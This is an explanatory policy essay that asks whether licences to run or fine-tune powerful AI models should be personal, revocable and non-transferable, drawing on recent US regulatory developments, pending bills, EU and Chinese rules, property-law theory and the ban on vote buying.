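# Should licences to run or fine-tune powerful AI models be personal, revocable and non-transferable?

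## What would a licence to run or fine-tune an AI model be, and who issues one now?

A licence to operate an AI model, or operating right, is permission to run the model, to fine-tune it (train it further to change its behaviour), or both. A government body or a company may issue one, and a person or an organisation may hold it. Anyone with an account at an AI service already has a limited operating right. The subject has become contentious because the strongest models can now find and exploit weaknesses in other people's software, which makes the right to run one worth much more, to both honest and dishonest holders, than the right to run a chatbot that drafts letters.

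An issuer could design a licence to run or fine-tune an AI model like a driving licence or like a tradable asset. A driving licence is personal because the driver has to pass a test to get it, not just pay a fee. It is non-transferable because she cannot sell, give, lend or bequeath it, and revocable because the state can cancel it before it expires. A share in a company has none of these features. A licence could also have some of them without the others. A government could auction rights to run a model and keep the power to cancel them, or it could vet every holder and still let holders sell to anyone who passes the same vetting. Which combination makes sense depends a good deal on what it physically takes to run a model and on who can permit or prevent it.

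### Running, fine-tuning and holding the weights

A large language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. To run the model, a computer converts the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights, through a long series of multiplications and additions, to calculate a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights don't change while the model runs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

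The hardware needed to run a model depends mostly on how much memory its weights take up. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs two data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Rounding each weight to half a byte lowers the model's quality somewhat but shrinks it to 35 gigabytes, which fits on an expensive desktop computer. A model with a trillion weights needs 25 of the same data-centre chips at two bytes a weight, or seven after rounding. Most households could not afford that many chips, but a mid-sized company easily could, as could anyone who rents them by the hour.

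Fine-tuning starts from a trained model's weights. Someone collects examples of the behaviour she wants, has the model attempt each one, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce it. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and *η* is a small number that sets the step size. Instructions typed to a model, by contrast, don't change the weights and stop working when the conversation ends.

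Another fine-tuning method, low-rank adaptation, takes relatively little computing power because it freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers, the add-on can be the product of two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096. Together these hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent of the original. The maker can post the add-on online as a small file, and anyone who has the same base model can attach it. A rule against transferring a fine-tuning right would therefore do little by itself to stop the add-on from spreading.

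Most people have only hosted access to AI models, which means the weights stay on the provider's computers and the user sends requests through an app or a programming interface. Strictly speaking, the provider runs the model and the user has a claim to a service. The provider can see each request, refuse it, or close the account. Some providers sell fine-tuning on the same terms. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains the model and keeps the altered weights.

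With open weights, the developer publishes the model file for download. Users can then use the model without anyone's cooperation, and the developer has no technical means of knowing what they do with it. Some arrangements fall between hosted access and open weights, such as a company receiving the weights under contract and running them on its own servers. "Revocable" is an ambiguous word for AI models because a provider can end hosted access by changing one entry in its database, while ending someone's use of a downloaded copy requires finding the copy or frightening its owner into deleting it.

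### What a licence can attach to, and who can issue it

The state licenses drivers and separately approves each type of car before the manufacturer may sell it, and a firm that carries passengers for money may need its own permit. AI policy has similar layers, and people often call all of them "licensing". A licence can attach to a person, such as a named security researcher, or to an organisation, such as a hospital or a laboratory, though somebody must still decide which employees may use it. It can also attach to a model, allowing a particular version with particular safeguards to go on the market, or to a chip, allowing that processor to keep working until a certain date.

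Issuers vary as much as holders do. A state can prohibit unlicensed activity and punish people who ignore the ban. A developer cannot punish anyone, but it can refuse to serve them on its own computers. A copyright holder can attach conditions to copies of a work and sue people who breach them, although it is unsettled how far, if at all, copyright protects model weights.

Put together, these possibilities give four forms that are either in use or on the table:

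- In a *state licence*, a public authority approves a holder or a model in advance, and acting without approval is an offence.
- *Developer's approval* is the ordinary form today. The provider opens an account on its own terms and may ask for more before it unlocks riskier functions, as OpenAI does for cybersecurity work through its Daybreak programme.
- A *written licence on open weights* is a text that comes with the download and sets out who may use the model and for what. The user accepts it by downloading, and usually nobody checks.
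- A *cryptographic licence on a chip* is still mostly a proposal. The chip would stop or slow down unless it held a recent code signed with the issuer's secret key, and the holder would have to keep coming back for new codes.

Several of these can apply to one user at once. A hospital that downloads an open model accepts the developer's written terms, might one day run the model on chips that need signed codes, and could also need a regulator's permit. Each issuer could then independently end the hospital's use, by different means and for different reasons.

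### No US statute requires a licence

Industry helped launch the idea of government licences for powerful AI models. OpenAI openly advocated them in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Legislators then took a different approach. CSIS sees a consensus forming around a lighter requirement that developers write and publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for and manage severe risks.

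No US statute in force in early December 2026 requires a licence to run or fine-tune an AI model. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Developers in those states must report to the authorities but do not need their approval first. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills passed a House committee over the summer and that none had reached the floor by mid-September. The accord that the heads of the largest AI companies signed with President Donald Trump in September is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*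 (AP, 2026).

A commentary at Just Security, a law and policy forum, argues that the president could not lawfully create a mandatory permit for AI models by order alone. He would need authority from an existing statute or a new one, it argues, and courts would quickly block an attempt to act without it. Existing statutes do give the government some power to restrict models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew them from the public.

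### Executive Order 14409 and "de facto" licensing

The United States has a practice of voluntary government review before a model is released. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after the developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to break into computer systems. Section 3 of the order covers model releases. As Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, it instructs the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark to test what a model can do in cyberspace, and then to design a framework through which a developer may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for the scheme. Developers who take part submit the model for government review up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

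On paper, all of this is optional. Under section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* treats that clause as the most important in the order because it rules out an "FDA for AI", a regulator like the agency that approves medicines, which people in Washington had been discussing for weeks. It also points out that a government test able to show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold is what a mandatory regime would need first.

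On 26 June, before the voluntary framework was finished, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models to "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". It had planned an open launch, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government had asked for the change. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. In early August officials reportedly finished the framework and declined to publish it.

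In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, sets out this sequence of events and argues that the administration now determines which standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. He says a body with those three powers is a licensing authority, whatever it calls itself. He does not think any single step amounts to licensing. In his account, the coercion comes from the sequence, because OpenAI received its request two weeks after the government had acted against Anthropic. Writers with other politics had made similar arguments earlier. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), described the order as a de facto involuntary regime of licensing and preapproval,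 and said he had thought so since Trump signed it.

The description seems right about the effect but slightly overstates the formality. OpenAI changed its launch, waited, and released after officials agreed, as a company would if it needed a permit. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's objection that it does not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". But an ordinary licence comes with an application, published criteria and a decision that the applicant can show to others or challenge in court, and this practice has none of them. A company that had ignored the request would have broken no publicly available rule. It is reasonable to infer from what happened to Anthropic that the company would have suffered for it, but OpenAI's own account mentions only a request. The Just Security argument therefore gives companies less protection than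 it appears to, because courts can strike down an unlawful order, but a company that goes along with a request has little to sue over.

The secrecy continued into the autumn. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) lists what is still unknown, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it. It is hard to say whether a clearance is closer to a driving licence or an asset, because nobody can say whether it belongs to the model or to the company, how long it lasts, or whether it would survive a sale of the company.

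For twelve days, only organisations on a list could use GPT-5.6. Accounts of how they got on the list differ slightly. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, describes the partners as vetted by the federal government, while OpenAI says it chose them and shared their participation with officials. The government may therefore have decided who could hold an operating right, or OpenAI may have decided while officials monitored its choices.

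### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several plans to replace this practice with a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that share a basic structure: a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a testing regime for advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. The table also includes two proposals of a different kind.

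| Proposal | Status | What needs permission, or can be stopped | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December | Each advanced model, before release | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy) | Discussion draft | A model that falls short of federal safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company |
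| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Revision of a House bill of July | A dangerous model; no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Rep. Greg Casar, Sen. Bernie Sanders) | Proposed bill | "Superintelligent" AI, permanently | No testing scheme reported |
| National AI Charter Act (Rep. Pramila Jayapal) | Framework without a bill | The company, with reapproval every ten years; high-risk systems, before release | A new charter authority manages federal testing |

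Of the three Commerce Department bills, only MONITOR would create a full licensing regime, because developers would need approval before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues remark that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The licence would be granted to the model. Requiring approval for release leaves a gap, because a developer can run a model on its own premises for months beforehand. The July version of OpenAI's process is triggered by release, as is MONITOR in Hashim and colleagues' summary.

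The SAFE AI draft goes further by having government evaluators test models before internal as well as external deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, require companies to keep capability growth within set limits and maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. That comes close to a condition on running a model, since it concerns what a developer may do with a system it already has. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, as Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

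The FRONTIER Act is harder to call a licence. On Saxena's account, its July form would require companies training frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. The revised version, according to a section-by-section summary that Trahan released on 19 November, would keep state laws that are more protective and override weaker ones, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. The bill in that headline would let the Homeland Security Department order shutdowns. A power to block models without binding safety standards is a little odd. The government could not tell a developer which standard its model had failed, and the decision would rest largely on an official's judgement of danger.

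Casar and Sanders's bill would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, meaning systems that exceed human abilities, according to Common Dreams. The choice between a personal and a saleable licence would not arise for banned systems. Jayapal's framework would license the organisation and also require federal approval of high-risk systems before release. Congress would have to approve an AI company's right to operate if it were worth $1 billion or more, while smaller companies would apply to the new authority. This system is modelled on the oversight of national banks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear how many businesses would need a charter.

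Public discussion of these bills deals at length with stopping a model, but less with revoking a permission and even less with transferring one. Under SAFE, for instance, the Commerce Secretary would gain the power to issue emergency halting orders almost at once, while most of the other measures would wait 18 months. A halting order could be used to refuse a release or to end a permission already given. Only the second is revocation, and even then a halt may be temporary, while a revocation is not. Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills on testing, blocking, liability and timing, but don't discuss what happens to an approval when a model changes hands.

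Whether a licence attaches to the model or to the company matters when either is sold. If a careful company wins approval for a model and then sells the model to a careless one, an approval attached to the model may pass to the buyer without anyone having assessed the buyer. If the approval attaches to the company, as a charter does, an investor can buy the whole company and the licence holder formally stays the same. A statute can deal with either case by requiring the issuer's consent to a transfer or takeover, but that requirement has to be written into it.

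None of this is close to becoming law. Bills that have not passed lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. AP still expects passage to be difficult under a president who has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. A separate Senate draft from John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. In September, Stan (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted that no text was public.

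### The European Union and China

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company needs no licence to put a general-purpose AI model on the market, though it must notify the European Commission if the model is large enough for the law to presume a "systemic risk". After release, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model, and require the provider to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it.

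In China, before a company offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion, it must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Legally this is a filing, but the regulator examines the service before accepting it, so in practice the company waits for approval. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes pre-release vetting in the United States, calls the Chinese system a government veto over AI products, which is a fair description for public services. But the generative AI rules do not cover organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so a Chinese factory or laboratory can run one internally without filing.

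As that exemption suggests, the Chinese scheme, like the American and European ones, is aimed mainly at the company that makes a model or offers it to others. Saxena notes that under the July version of FRONTIER, companies that only use AI tools built by someone else would face the lightest requirements. In car terms, governments have been arguing about type approval and the manufacturer's permit, and hardly at all about the driver. For the most part, the developer decides whether a bank may fine-tune a model on its own records, a security consultant may use a version with fewer restrictions, or a student may run a downloaded copy on a rented chip. It does this through its account rules, its vetting programmes and the licence text that comes with the download, and it can usually change any of these for new users without asking a government.

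## What separates a personal right from one that can be sold?

When a developer approves someone to use a restricted model, it usually vets her, forbids her to pass the account on, and keeps the option of closing it. Each of these conditions can be imposed without the others, though the word "personal" can be used for all three. She gets the right because she passed the vetting, the ban on transfer limits what she can do with it, and the closure clause lets the developer take it back. A good reason for one condition may therefore not justify another.

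### Powers of the holder and powers of the issuer

Wesley Hohfeld, an American law professor, complained in 1913 that lawyers tried to describe every legal relation as a right or a duty, although many are neither. His alternative scheme, which Pomona College sets out in a table, pairs each legal position with the position of the person on the other side. If one person has a right in the strict sense, someone else has a duty to her. If she has a privilege, she is free to act, and nobody has a right that she refrain. If she has a power, she can change another person's legal position, and that person has a liability, which means only that his position can be changed. If she has an immunity, another person cannot change her legal position, and that person has a disability.

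An operating right is mainly a privilege, because it permits the holder to run the model when doing so would otherwise breach a contract or a law. A customer with hosted access also has a right in the strict sense if her contract obliges the provider to serve her. If the operating right is transferable, the holder also has the power to end her own permission and create the same permission in someone else, whom the issuer must accept. If she lacks that power, the issuer has an immunity against holders it did not choose. Revocability is the issuer's power to end the permission early, and the holder has a matching liability to lose it. Transferability and revocability are powers of different parties, so granting one does not affect the other.

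Whether a right is personal depends on the reason the holder has it, such as a test she passed or a job she does, and not on anyone's powers.

| Example | Personal? | Can the holder transfer it? | Can the issuer revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote in a national election | Yes, through citizenship and age | No | Only in narrow cases, such as imprisonment in some countries |
| Driving licence | Yes, through a test | No | Yes |
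| US sulphur dioxide allowance | No | Yes | Yes, because Congress reserved the power |
| Freehold land | No | Yes | No, though the state can force a sale |

The personal rights in this table are also the ones that holders cannot transfer. The two features usually go together, but there are exceptions in both directions. Airlines sell tickets to anyone who pays, but most won't let a passenger give a ticket to a friend. A council tenant in England gets her home because the council judges that she needs it, but she can swap it for another social tenant's home if her landlord consents. She can lose the tenancy if she takes money for the swap.

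A ban on transfer can also take away the holder's power to sell, so that an attempted sale has no legal effect and the buyer gets no right. Or it can be only a promise not to sell, in which case the sale works, the buyer has the right, and the seller owes damages. An issuer that worries about who runs a model needs the first kind, because damages from the seller would still leave the buyer with the right. Neither kind physically prevents someone else from using the model, since a password works for whoever types it.

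### Rights that go with a role

In *The Democratic Firm*, David Ellerman argues that companies should belong to the people who work in them, based on a distinction between personal rights and property rights. Someone holds a personal right because she satisfies a qualification, such as playing a certain "functional role". For basic human rights the qualification is being human, and for a vote in a town it is living there. A property right requires no role, and its owner either acquired it from a previous owner or was the first to appropriate it.

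Ellerman therefore argues that nobody should be able to sell a personal right. A buyer without the role that qualifies someone for the right would get a right intended for other people, while a buyer with the role already qualifies and has no need to buy it.

Ellerman also tests whether an existing right is personal or property by asking what happens to it when the holder dies. A citizen's vote, a worker's vote in her union and a member's vote in a cooperative all end with the person, whereas a shareholder's votes pass to her heirs along with the shares. As one would expect, a driving licence is a personal right by this test and a house is property.

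A developer might approve a security engineer at a group of hospitals to use a model with fewer restrictions than the public version, so that she can look for flaws in the hospitals' software. Two years later, she leaves for a company that makes mobile games. If her approval is tied to her role, it ends on her last day, and her replacement applies in his own name and pays her nothing. If her new job also involves security testing, she can apply again. The developer can probably reuse its check on her identity, but it will need to review what she now wants the model for. If the new job involves no security testing, an approval she had bought would still let her use the model, even though she no longer has systems to defend.

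Her approval lapses under its own terms when she leaves the job, like a staff pass, and the only thing she could dispute is whether she has really left. If the developer ended the approval while she was still in the job, that would be revocation, and she could reasonably ask for an explanation.

Other designs would give different results. If the approval were personal, like a driving licence, she would take it with her to the games company. If the hospital group held it as an organisation, it would stay with the group, which would choose her successor, someone the developer might never have vetted. If it were a tradable asset, the first question would be whether she or her employer owned it, and the owner could sell it to a stranger.

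If she died in the job, her husband would inherit her laptop but not the approval. If the laptop contained a downloaded model or a fine-tuned add-on, he would have a working copy that he had no permission to run. Ellerman's test gives the right answer about the permission, but the permission to use software and the means of using it can end up with different people.

The example also shows that "role" is vague. The engineer's role could be "security engineer at these hospitals", "security engineer", or just "person with a clean record who has passed the vetting". She loses the approval when she changes jobs only under the narrowest description. The inheritance test doesn't help to choose between them, because death ends all three. An issuer that wants to tie a licence to a role has to write the role into the terms and say which events end it.

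The test also works less well in some cases. Someone with a life interest in a house can't leave that interest to her heirs, but she can generally sell it while she lives, so a right that can't be inherited may still be saleable. Companies also don't die as people do. For a licence that the hospital group itself holds, the nearest equivalent of death is insolvency, so the question is whether a liquidator could sell the licence along with the scanners.

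### Compensation, gifts and conditions of use

Ellerman's distinction leaves open what an issuer owes the holder when it takes a right back. Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) offers a way to think about this. It describes three ways of protecting "entitlements", the law's decisions about which side prevails when people's interests conflict. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement has to buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone can take or destroy it by paying a value set by a court or other public body. Under an inalienability rule, the law forbids a sale even between a willing buyer and a willing seller.

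The same thing can fall under all three rules, depending on the situation. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a property rule protects a man's house when a neighbour wants to buy it, a liability rule when the government takes it for public use, and an inalienability rule when the owner is drunk or incompetent.

Suppose a laboratory would not give up its right to run a model for less than $500,000, and a tribunal would value that right at $300,000. Under a property rule, a government that wanted the laboratory to stop would have to offer at least $500,000. Under a liability rule, it could end the right for $300,000 without the laboratory's agreement. With an ordinary revocable licence, the government would pay nothing. Free revocation doesn't fit neatly under any of the three rules. It is probably best to say that the laboratory was only ever entitled to run the model until the issuer told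 it to stop.

A holder can be compensated for losing a right that can't be sold. Calabresi and Melamed expect the state both to forbid the sale of an inalienable entitlement and to set the compensation for taking or destroying it. A government could therefore ban the sale of AI licences and still pay holders whose licences it cancels early through no fault of theirs. Without a market price, a tribunal would have to estimate the loss from something like the laboratory's spending on equipment and staff.

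A restriction on sale is only one of the limits an issuer can place on a holder. In an influential 1985 article, Susan Rose-Ackerman, a scholar of law and economics, separated limits on who may hold a thing, what the holder may do with it and how the holder may transfer it. The engineer's approval could have all three: only vetted security staff may hold it, they may use it only on their employer's systems, and they may not transfer it. A developer could loosen any of these limits and tighten another to compensate.

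Fennell (2009), in *Adjusting Alienability*, argues that alienability is a dimension of ownership that lawmakers can adjust in many ways besides allowing or banning transfers. They can, for instance, control the price or require an auction. They can also ban ordinary sales but let holders sell the right back, which gives those who no longer need it a reason to give it up.

The legal scholar Richard Epstein, whom Fennell quotes, sees limits on transfer as a substitute for acting directly against misuse where that is "costly and uncertain". If he is right, a provider of hosted access should need such limits less than most issuers do, because it can refuse bad requests when it recognises them. A developer that has handed over the weights has no such control. But it also can't see whether the holder has copied them for someone else, so a ban on transfer is hardest to enforce where the developer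 most needs it.

A ban on resale also affects who applies. Rose-Ackerman pointed out that a government that cannot easily identify the people it wants to benefit can attach restrictions that bother those people less than everyone else. The security engineer wants to use the model, so a rule against reselling her access barely affects her. A broker who planned to collect approvals and sell them has no reason to apply. The ban deters only people who want to resell, so a criminal who intends to use the model himself will accept it as readily as the engineer does.

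People may also give away some things that they may not sell, such as human organs and, in some countries, blood. Radin (1987) examines such things in *Market-Inalienability*. She argues that putting a price on certain things, including bodily integrity, leads us to think of people as collections of tradable parts and so damages our conception of what it is to be a person. Radin uses the word "personal" differently from Ellerman. She calls property "personal" if its owner has become so attached to it that replacing it with money would harm the owner, and "fungible" if it would not.

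The engineer's approval is personal in Ellerman's sense because it depends on her role. In Radin's sense it is probably fungible, since most engineers would happily exchange access to one model for access to a comparable one. But Radin counts work among the things that can be integral to a person, so someone whose whole career depended on one model might have a better claim to a personal right. Even then, Radin's rule would be wrong for a dangerous model, because it forbids sales but allows gifts, and an engineer who gives her access to a criminal does as much damage as one who sells it to him. A restriction based on danger has to cover gifts, loans and inheritance as well as sales.

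In *Social-Republican Property*, the law professor William Simon (1992) describes a kind of ownership that lies between Ellerman's two categories. He uses the title phrase for property that private individuals hold on two conditions: they must be active, or at least potentially active, members of a community built around the property, and inequality among members is limited. His familiar examples are shares in some producer cooperatives and in "limited equity" housing cooperatives. The member has a real economic stake, but she can't cash it out whenever she likes and leave it to an absentee investor.

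Simon distinguishes a strict version, in which members cannot transfer their shares, from a looser one, in which they need the other members' consent. Some owners must also live on the property or keep using it. In much of the American West, for example, a user keeps the right to draw water only by continuing to use it. An AI licence could lapse after six months without use, which would discourage companies from stockpiling licences they don't need. Simon warns that such conditions don't always work, because Western water law recognises corporate and absentee owners, who can meet the requirement in ways that defeat its purpose. A company could likewise keep idle AI licences by running a trivial job every few months.

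The limit on inequality protects against concentration in a way that tying licences to roles does not. Ellerman, who also worries about concentration, compares a society in which every right can be sold to a ship with untied cargo. When a wave shifts the cargo to one side, the ship tilts, and the tilt shifts more cargo. Attaching votes to people prevents this because nobody can acquire a second person's vote. But if AI licences were attached to jobs, a company that wanted 5,000 of them could hire 5,000 qualified engineers and direct all their work. To prevent that, an issuer would need something closer to Simon's second condition, such as a cap on the number of licences that serve one employer.

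Simon admits that the kind of property he describes has a "troubling tendency toward exclusiveness", because the people who benefit from it may prefer not to share it. This is a reason to be careful about who must consent to the transfer of an AI licence. If approved security firms could vote on whether to admit another firm, they would be judging a competitor. A public issuer has less to gain from refusing, but a developer that sells its own security services might also be judging a competitor.

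### Three meanings of "inalienable"

People often call personal rights inalienable, but the word can mislead. In *Rights You Can't Give Away*, Rogers says his students define an inalienable right as one the government can't take away. He corrects them by explaining that it is a right its holder can't give away, and that it is just as wrong for a government to take an alienable right as an inalienable one. In a narrower sense, an inalienable right is one the holder can't sell, whatever else she may do with it.

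A revocable, non-transferable AI licence is inalienable only in the sense that the holder can't sell it or pass it on. She can give it up by closing her account, and the issuer can take it away. So the phrase "personal right" makes such a licence sound more secure than it is. Ellerman's leading examples, human rights and political votes, are rights that a decent state does not cancel at an official's discretion. The engineer can't sell her approval, just as she can't sell her vote, but the approval gives her much less protection against the body that granted it. In one respect the ban on sale weakens her position, because she can't sell the licence when she fears losing it, whereas a landowner who fears that the government will turn against her can try to sell first, though at a reduced price.

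Ellerman's argument against sale has weaknesses when applied to licences. He is right that a buyer who already has the role need not buy the right, but only if everyone with the role gets it. During the twelve days when only listed organisations could use GPT-5.6, a bank with an excellent security team might have qualified and still been left out. It would then have had a reason to pay for another organisation's place. Where an issuer approves everyone who qualifies, and an application costs $300 and takes three weeks, few people will pay $10,000 for somebody else's licence. A high price would therefore suggest that the issuer was rationing licences, but it would be weak evidence of how well the issuer vetted people.

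The other half of the argument, that a buyer without the role should not have the right, is sound, but it counts only against sales in which nobody checks the buyer. If transfers required the issuer's consent, the issuer would refuse buyers who lacked the role, and Ellerman's argument gives no reason to refuse buyers who have it.

A more basic difficulty is that Ellerman assumes the right belongs to a role, which is what people disagree about in the case of AI. He justifies the assumption for votes by separating the people an organisation governs, who take orders from its managers, from those it merely affects, such as suppliers and neighbours. Democracy, he argues, requires that the governed have ultimate control, so the votes belong to them. But the right to run an AI model gives its holder no share in governing anyone. The hospitals' patients, whose records an attacker might steal with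 the model's help, are affected by it, and Ellerman would give affected people a right to constrain what others do. That might support a public veto over dangerous uses, but it isn't a reason to give the right to run the model to security engineers rather than to whoever pays most.

Another of Ellerman's arguments better supports role-tied licences. He holds that some things cannot in fact be transferred, whatever a contract says. An employee who commits a crime on her employer's orders is still responsible for it, because her employment contract can't transfer that responsibility to the employer. Similarly, the security engineer can give someone her password, but not the judgement and record that persuaded the developer to trust her. If the developer approved her because of that judgement and record, it has no reason to extend the approval to a buyer it knows nothing about.

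How much the user's judgement matters depends on what the model can do. It matters a great deal for a model that can break into hospital networks, but very little for one that drafts letters. A company could sell its unused subscriptions for a letter-drafting model to the firm next door without putting anyone in danger.

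## Why can votes and public offices not be sold, and does the reason apply to AI?

The vote is Ellerman's clearest example of a right that belongs to a role, and hardly anyone objects to the ban on selling it. *Political Vote Buying Statutes* (Holzer, 2009) explains that US federal law and all fifty states prohibit vote buying in primary and general elections, whether the buyer pays in cash, cigarettes or food vouchers. Votes outside elections are often exempt from these laws. People agree much less about why the ban is right. In *Vote Buying* (2000), Hasen examines the arguments from equality, efficiency and inalienability, and finds the usual rationales easier to dispute than they look. A licence to run an AI model resembles a vote only in some respects, so perhaps only some of these arguments apply to it.

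### Mill's argument that a vote is a trust

The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that a voter holds her vote in trust, for the benefit of other people as well as herself. Her vote helps decide which laws everyone must obey, so it gives her power over others, and he thought nobody could have a moral right to such power for her own sake. He compared her to a juror, whose personal wishes should have no bearing on the verdict. If the vote were a right, he argued, there would be no ground for blaming a voter who sold it, since the owner of a house or a government bond may do what suits him with it.

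In that chapter, Mill argued against the secret ballot. He reasoned that if a voter acts for the public, the public is entitled to see how she votes, except where a landlord or employer could use the knowledge to coerce her. Democracies later adopted the secret ballot, and it became one of the main practical obstacles to vote buying, because a buyer can't check how the seller voted. It also made the voter an unusual trustee, since she never has to account for how she votes.

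In *Vote Markets* (2014), the philosopher Christopher Freiman argues that selling votes should be legal. He accepts that voters may have a moral duty to serve the public, a view of Mill's that Michael Sandel and Debra Satz have revived, but he denies that the law should enforce it. A farmer may legally vote for whoever promises him the largest subsidy, and officials count votes for openly racist candidates. If serving the public were a legal condition of voting, the state could make voters pass an exam, or could discard votes for candidates not on an approved list, and few supporters of democracy would allow either.

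That is a good reply to anyone who relies on the trust argument alone. But a ban on selling differs from a list of acceptable candidates, because officials can detect a payment without judging who deserves to win. To draw up the list, they would have to make that judgement, which an election is supposed to leave to voters.

### The harm to other voters

Suppose that 101 people vote on a measure that would cost each of them $50. As far as one voter can tell, each of the other 100 is as likely to support the measure as to oppose it. Her vote changes the result only if they split 50 to 50, which is as likely as getting exactly 50 heads in 100 coin tosses, about 8 per cent. Her vote is therefore worth about $4 to her (8 per cent of $50), so selling it for $5 looks like a good deal.

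If a measure would cost each of 101 voters $50 and earn a vote buyer $1,000, he can buy 51 votes at $5 each and win. He spends $255 and ends up $745 ahead. Each seller loses $45 and each of the other 50 voters loses $50, so the voters together lose $4,795. The sellers agree because each considers only how her own vote is likely to affect her own finances. She ignores the cost to the other 100 voters and doesn't allow for the other sales.

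But if exactly 51 people sell and everyone else votes against the measure, each seller's vote is decisive, and a seller who realised this would want at least $50 for it. At that price, 51 votes cost $2,550, more than the measure is worth to the buyer. The buyer can avoid this by buying 60 votes at $5 each, for $300. No single seller can then stop the measure by backing out, so each may as well take the money.

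*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that, in theory, an outsider can steer a committee at no cost if he can reward decisive votes differently from others. Here, the buyer would promise each voter $51 if her vote for the measure was decisive, and one cent if it wasn't. Whatever the others do, she is slightly better off voting for it. So all 101 vote for it, no vote is decisive, and the buyer pays $1.01. He has to know how people voted to keep his promise, which is another reason to value the secret ballot.

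Voters can also hurt one another by trading votes among themselves, without any outside buyer. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, retell an example that William Riker and Steven Brams published in 1973. Three voters face six proposals, and if all six pass, each voter is better off by 2. Any two voters can trade a vote on one proposal for a vote on another. Each trade benefits the pair who make it, but it defeats two proposals and hurts the third voter. After each pair has traded once, all six proposals have failed and every voter's gain is zero.

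Trading votes can also help. Suppose 50 voters would each gain $500 from a measure and the other 51 would each lose $10. The majority would reject it, although it would produce $25,000 in gains and $510 in losses. If the 50 supporters paid one opponent $20 to change sides, the measure would pass. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), that letting people with strong opinions compensate people with weak ones could greatly benefit both groups. Freiman makes the same case for vote markets, because one person, one vote doesn't reflect how much each voter cares.

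Casella and Macé find that, in the theory so far, vote markets are usually inefficient and improve on a ban on trading only under strong assumptions. They report better results from schemes that let voters save their own votes for the decisions they care most about but not trade them.

Freiman also objects, drawing on Sandel, that if the buyer had persuaded 51 people with a speech, everyone else would have lost just as much, yet nobody would ban speeches. He adds that an ordinary vote can impose costs on the losing side too. He is right that harm to others alone can't justify a ban. But to win with a speech, the buyer would have to convince people that a measure costing them $50 each was good for them, whereas a $5 payment works even on voters who know exactly what the measure will do.

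### Equality and vote markets

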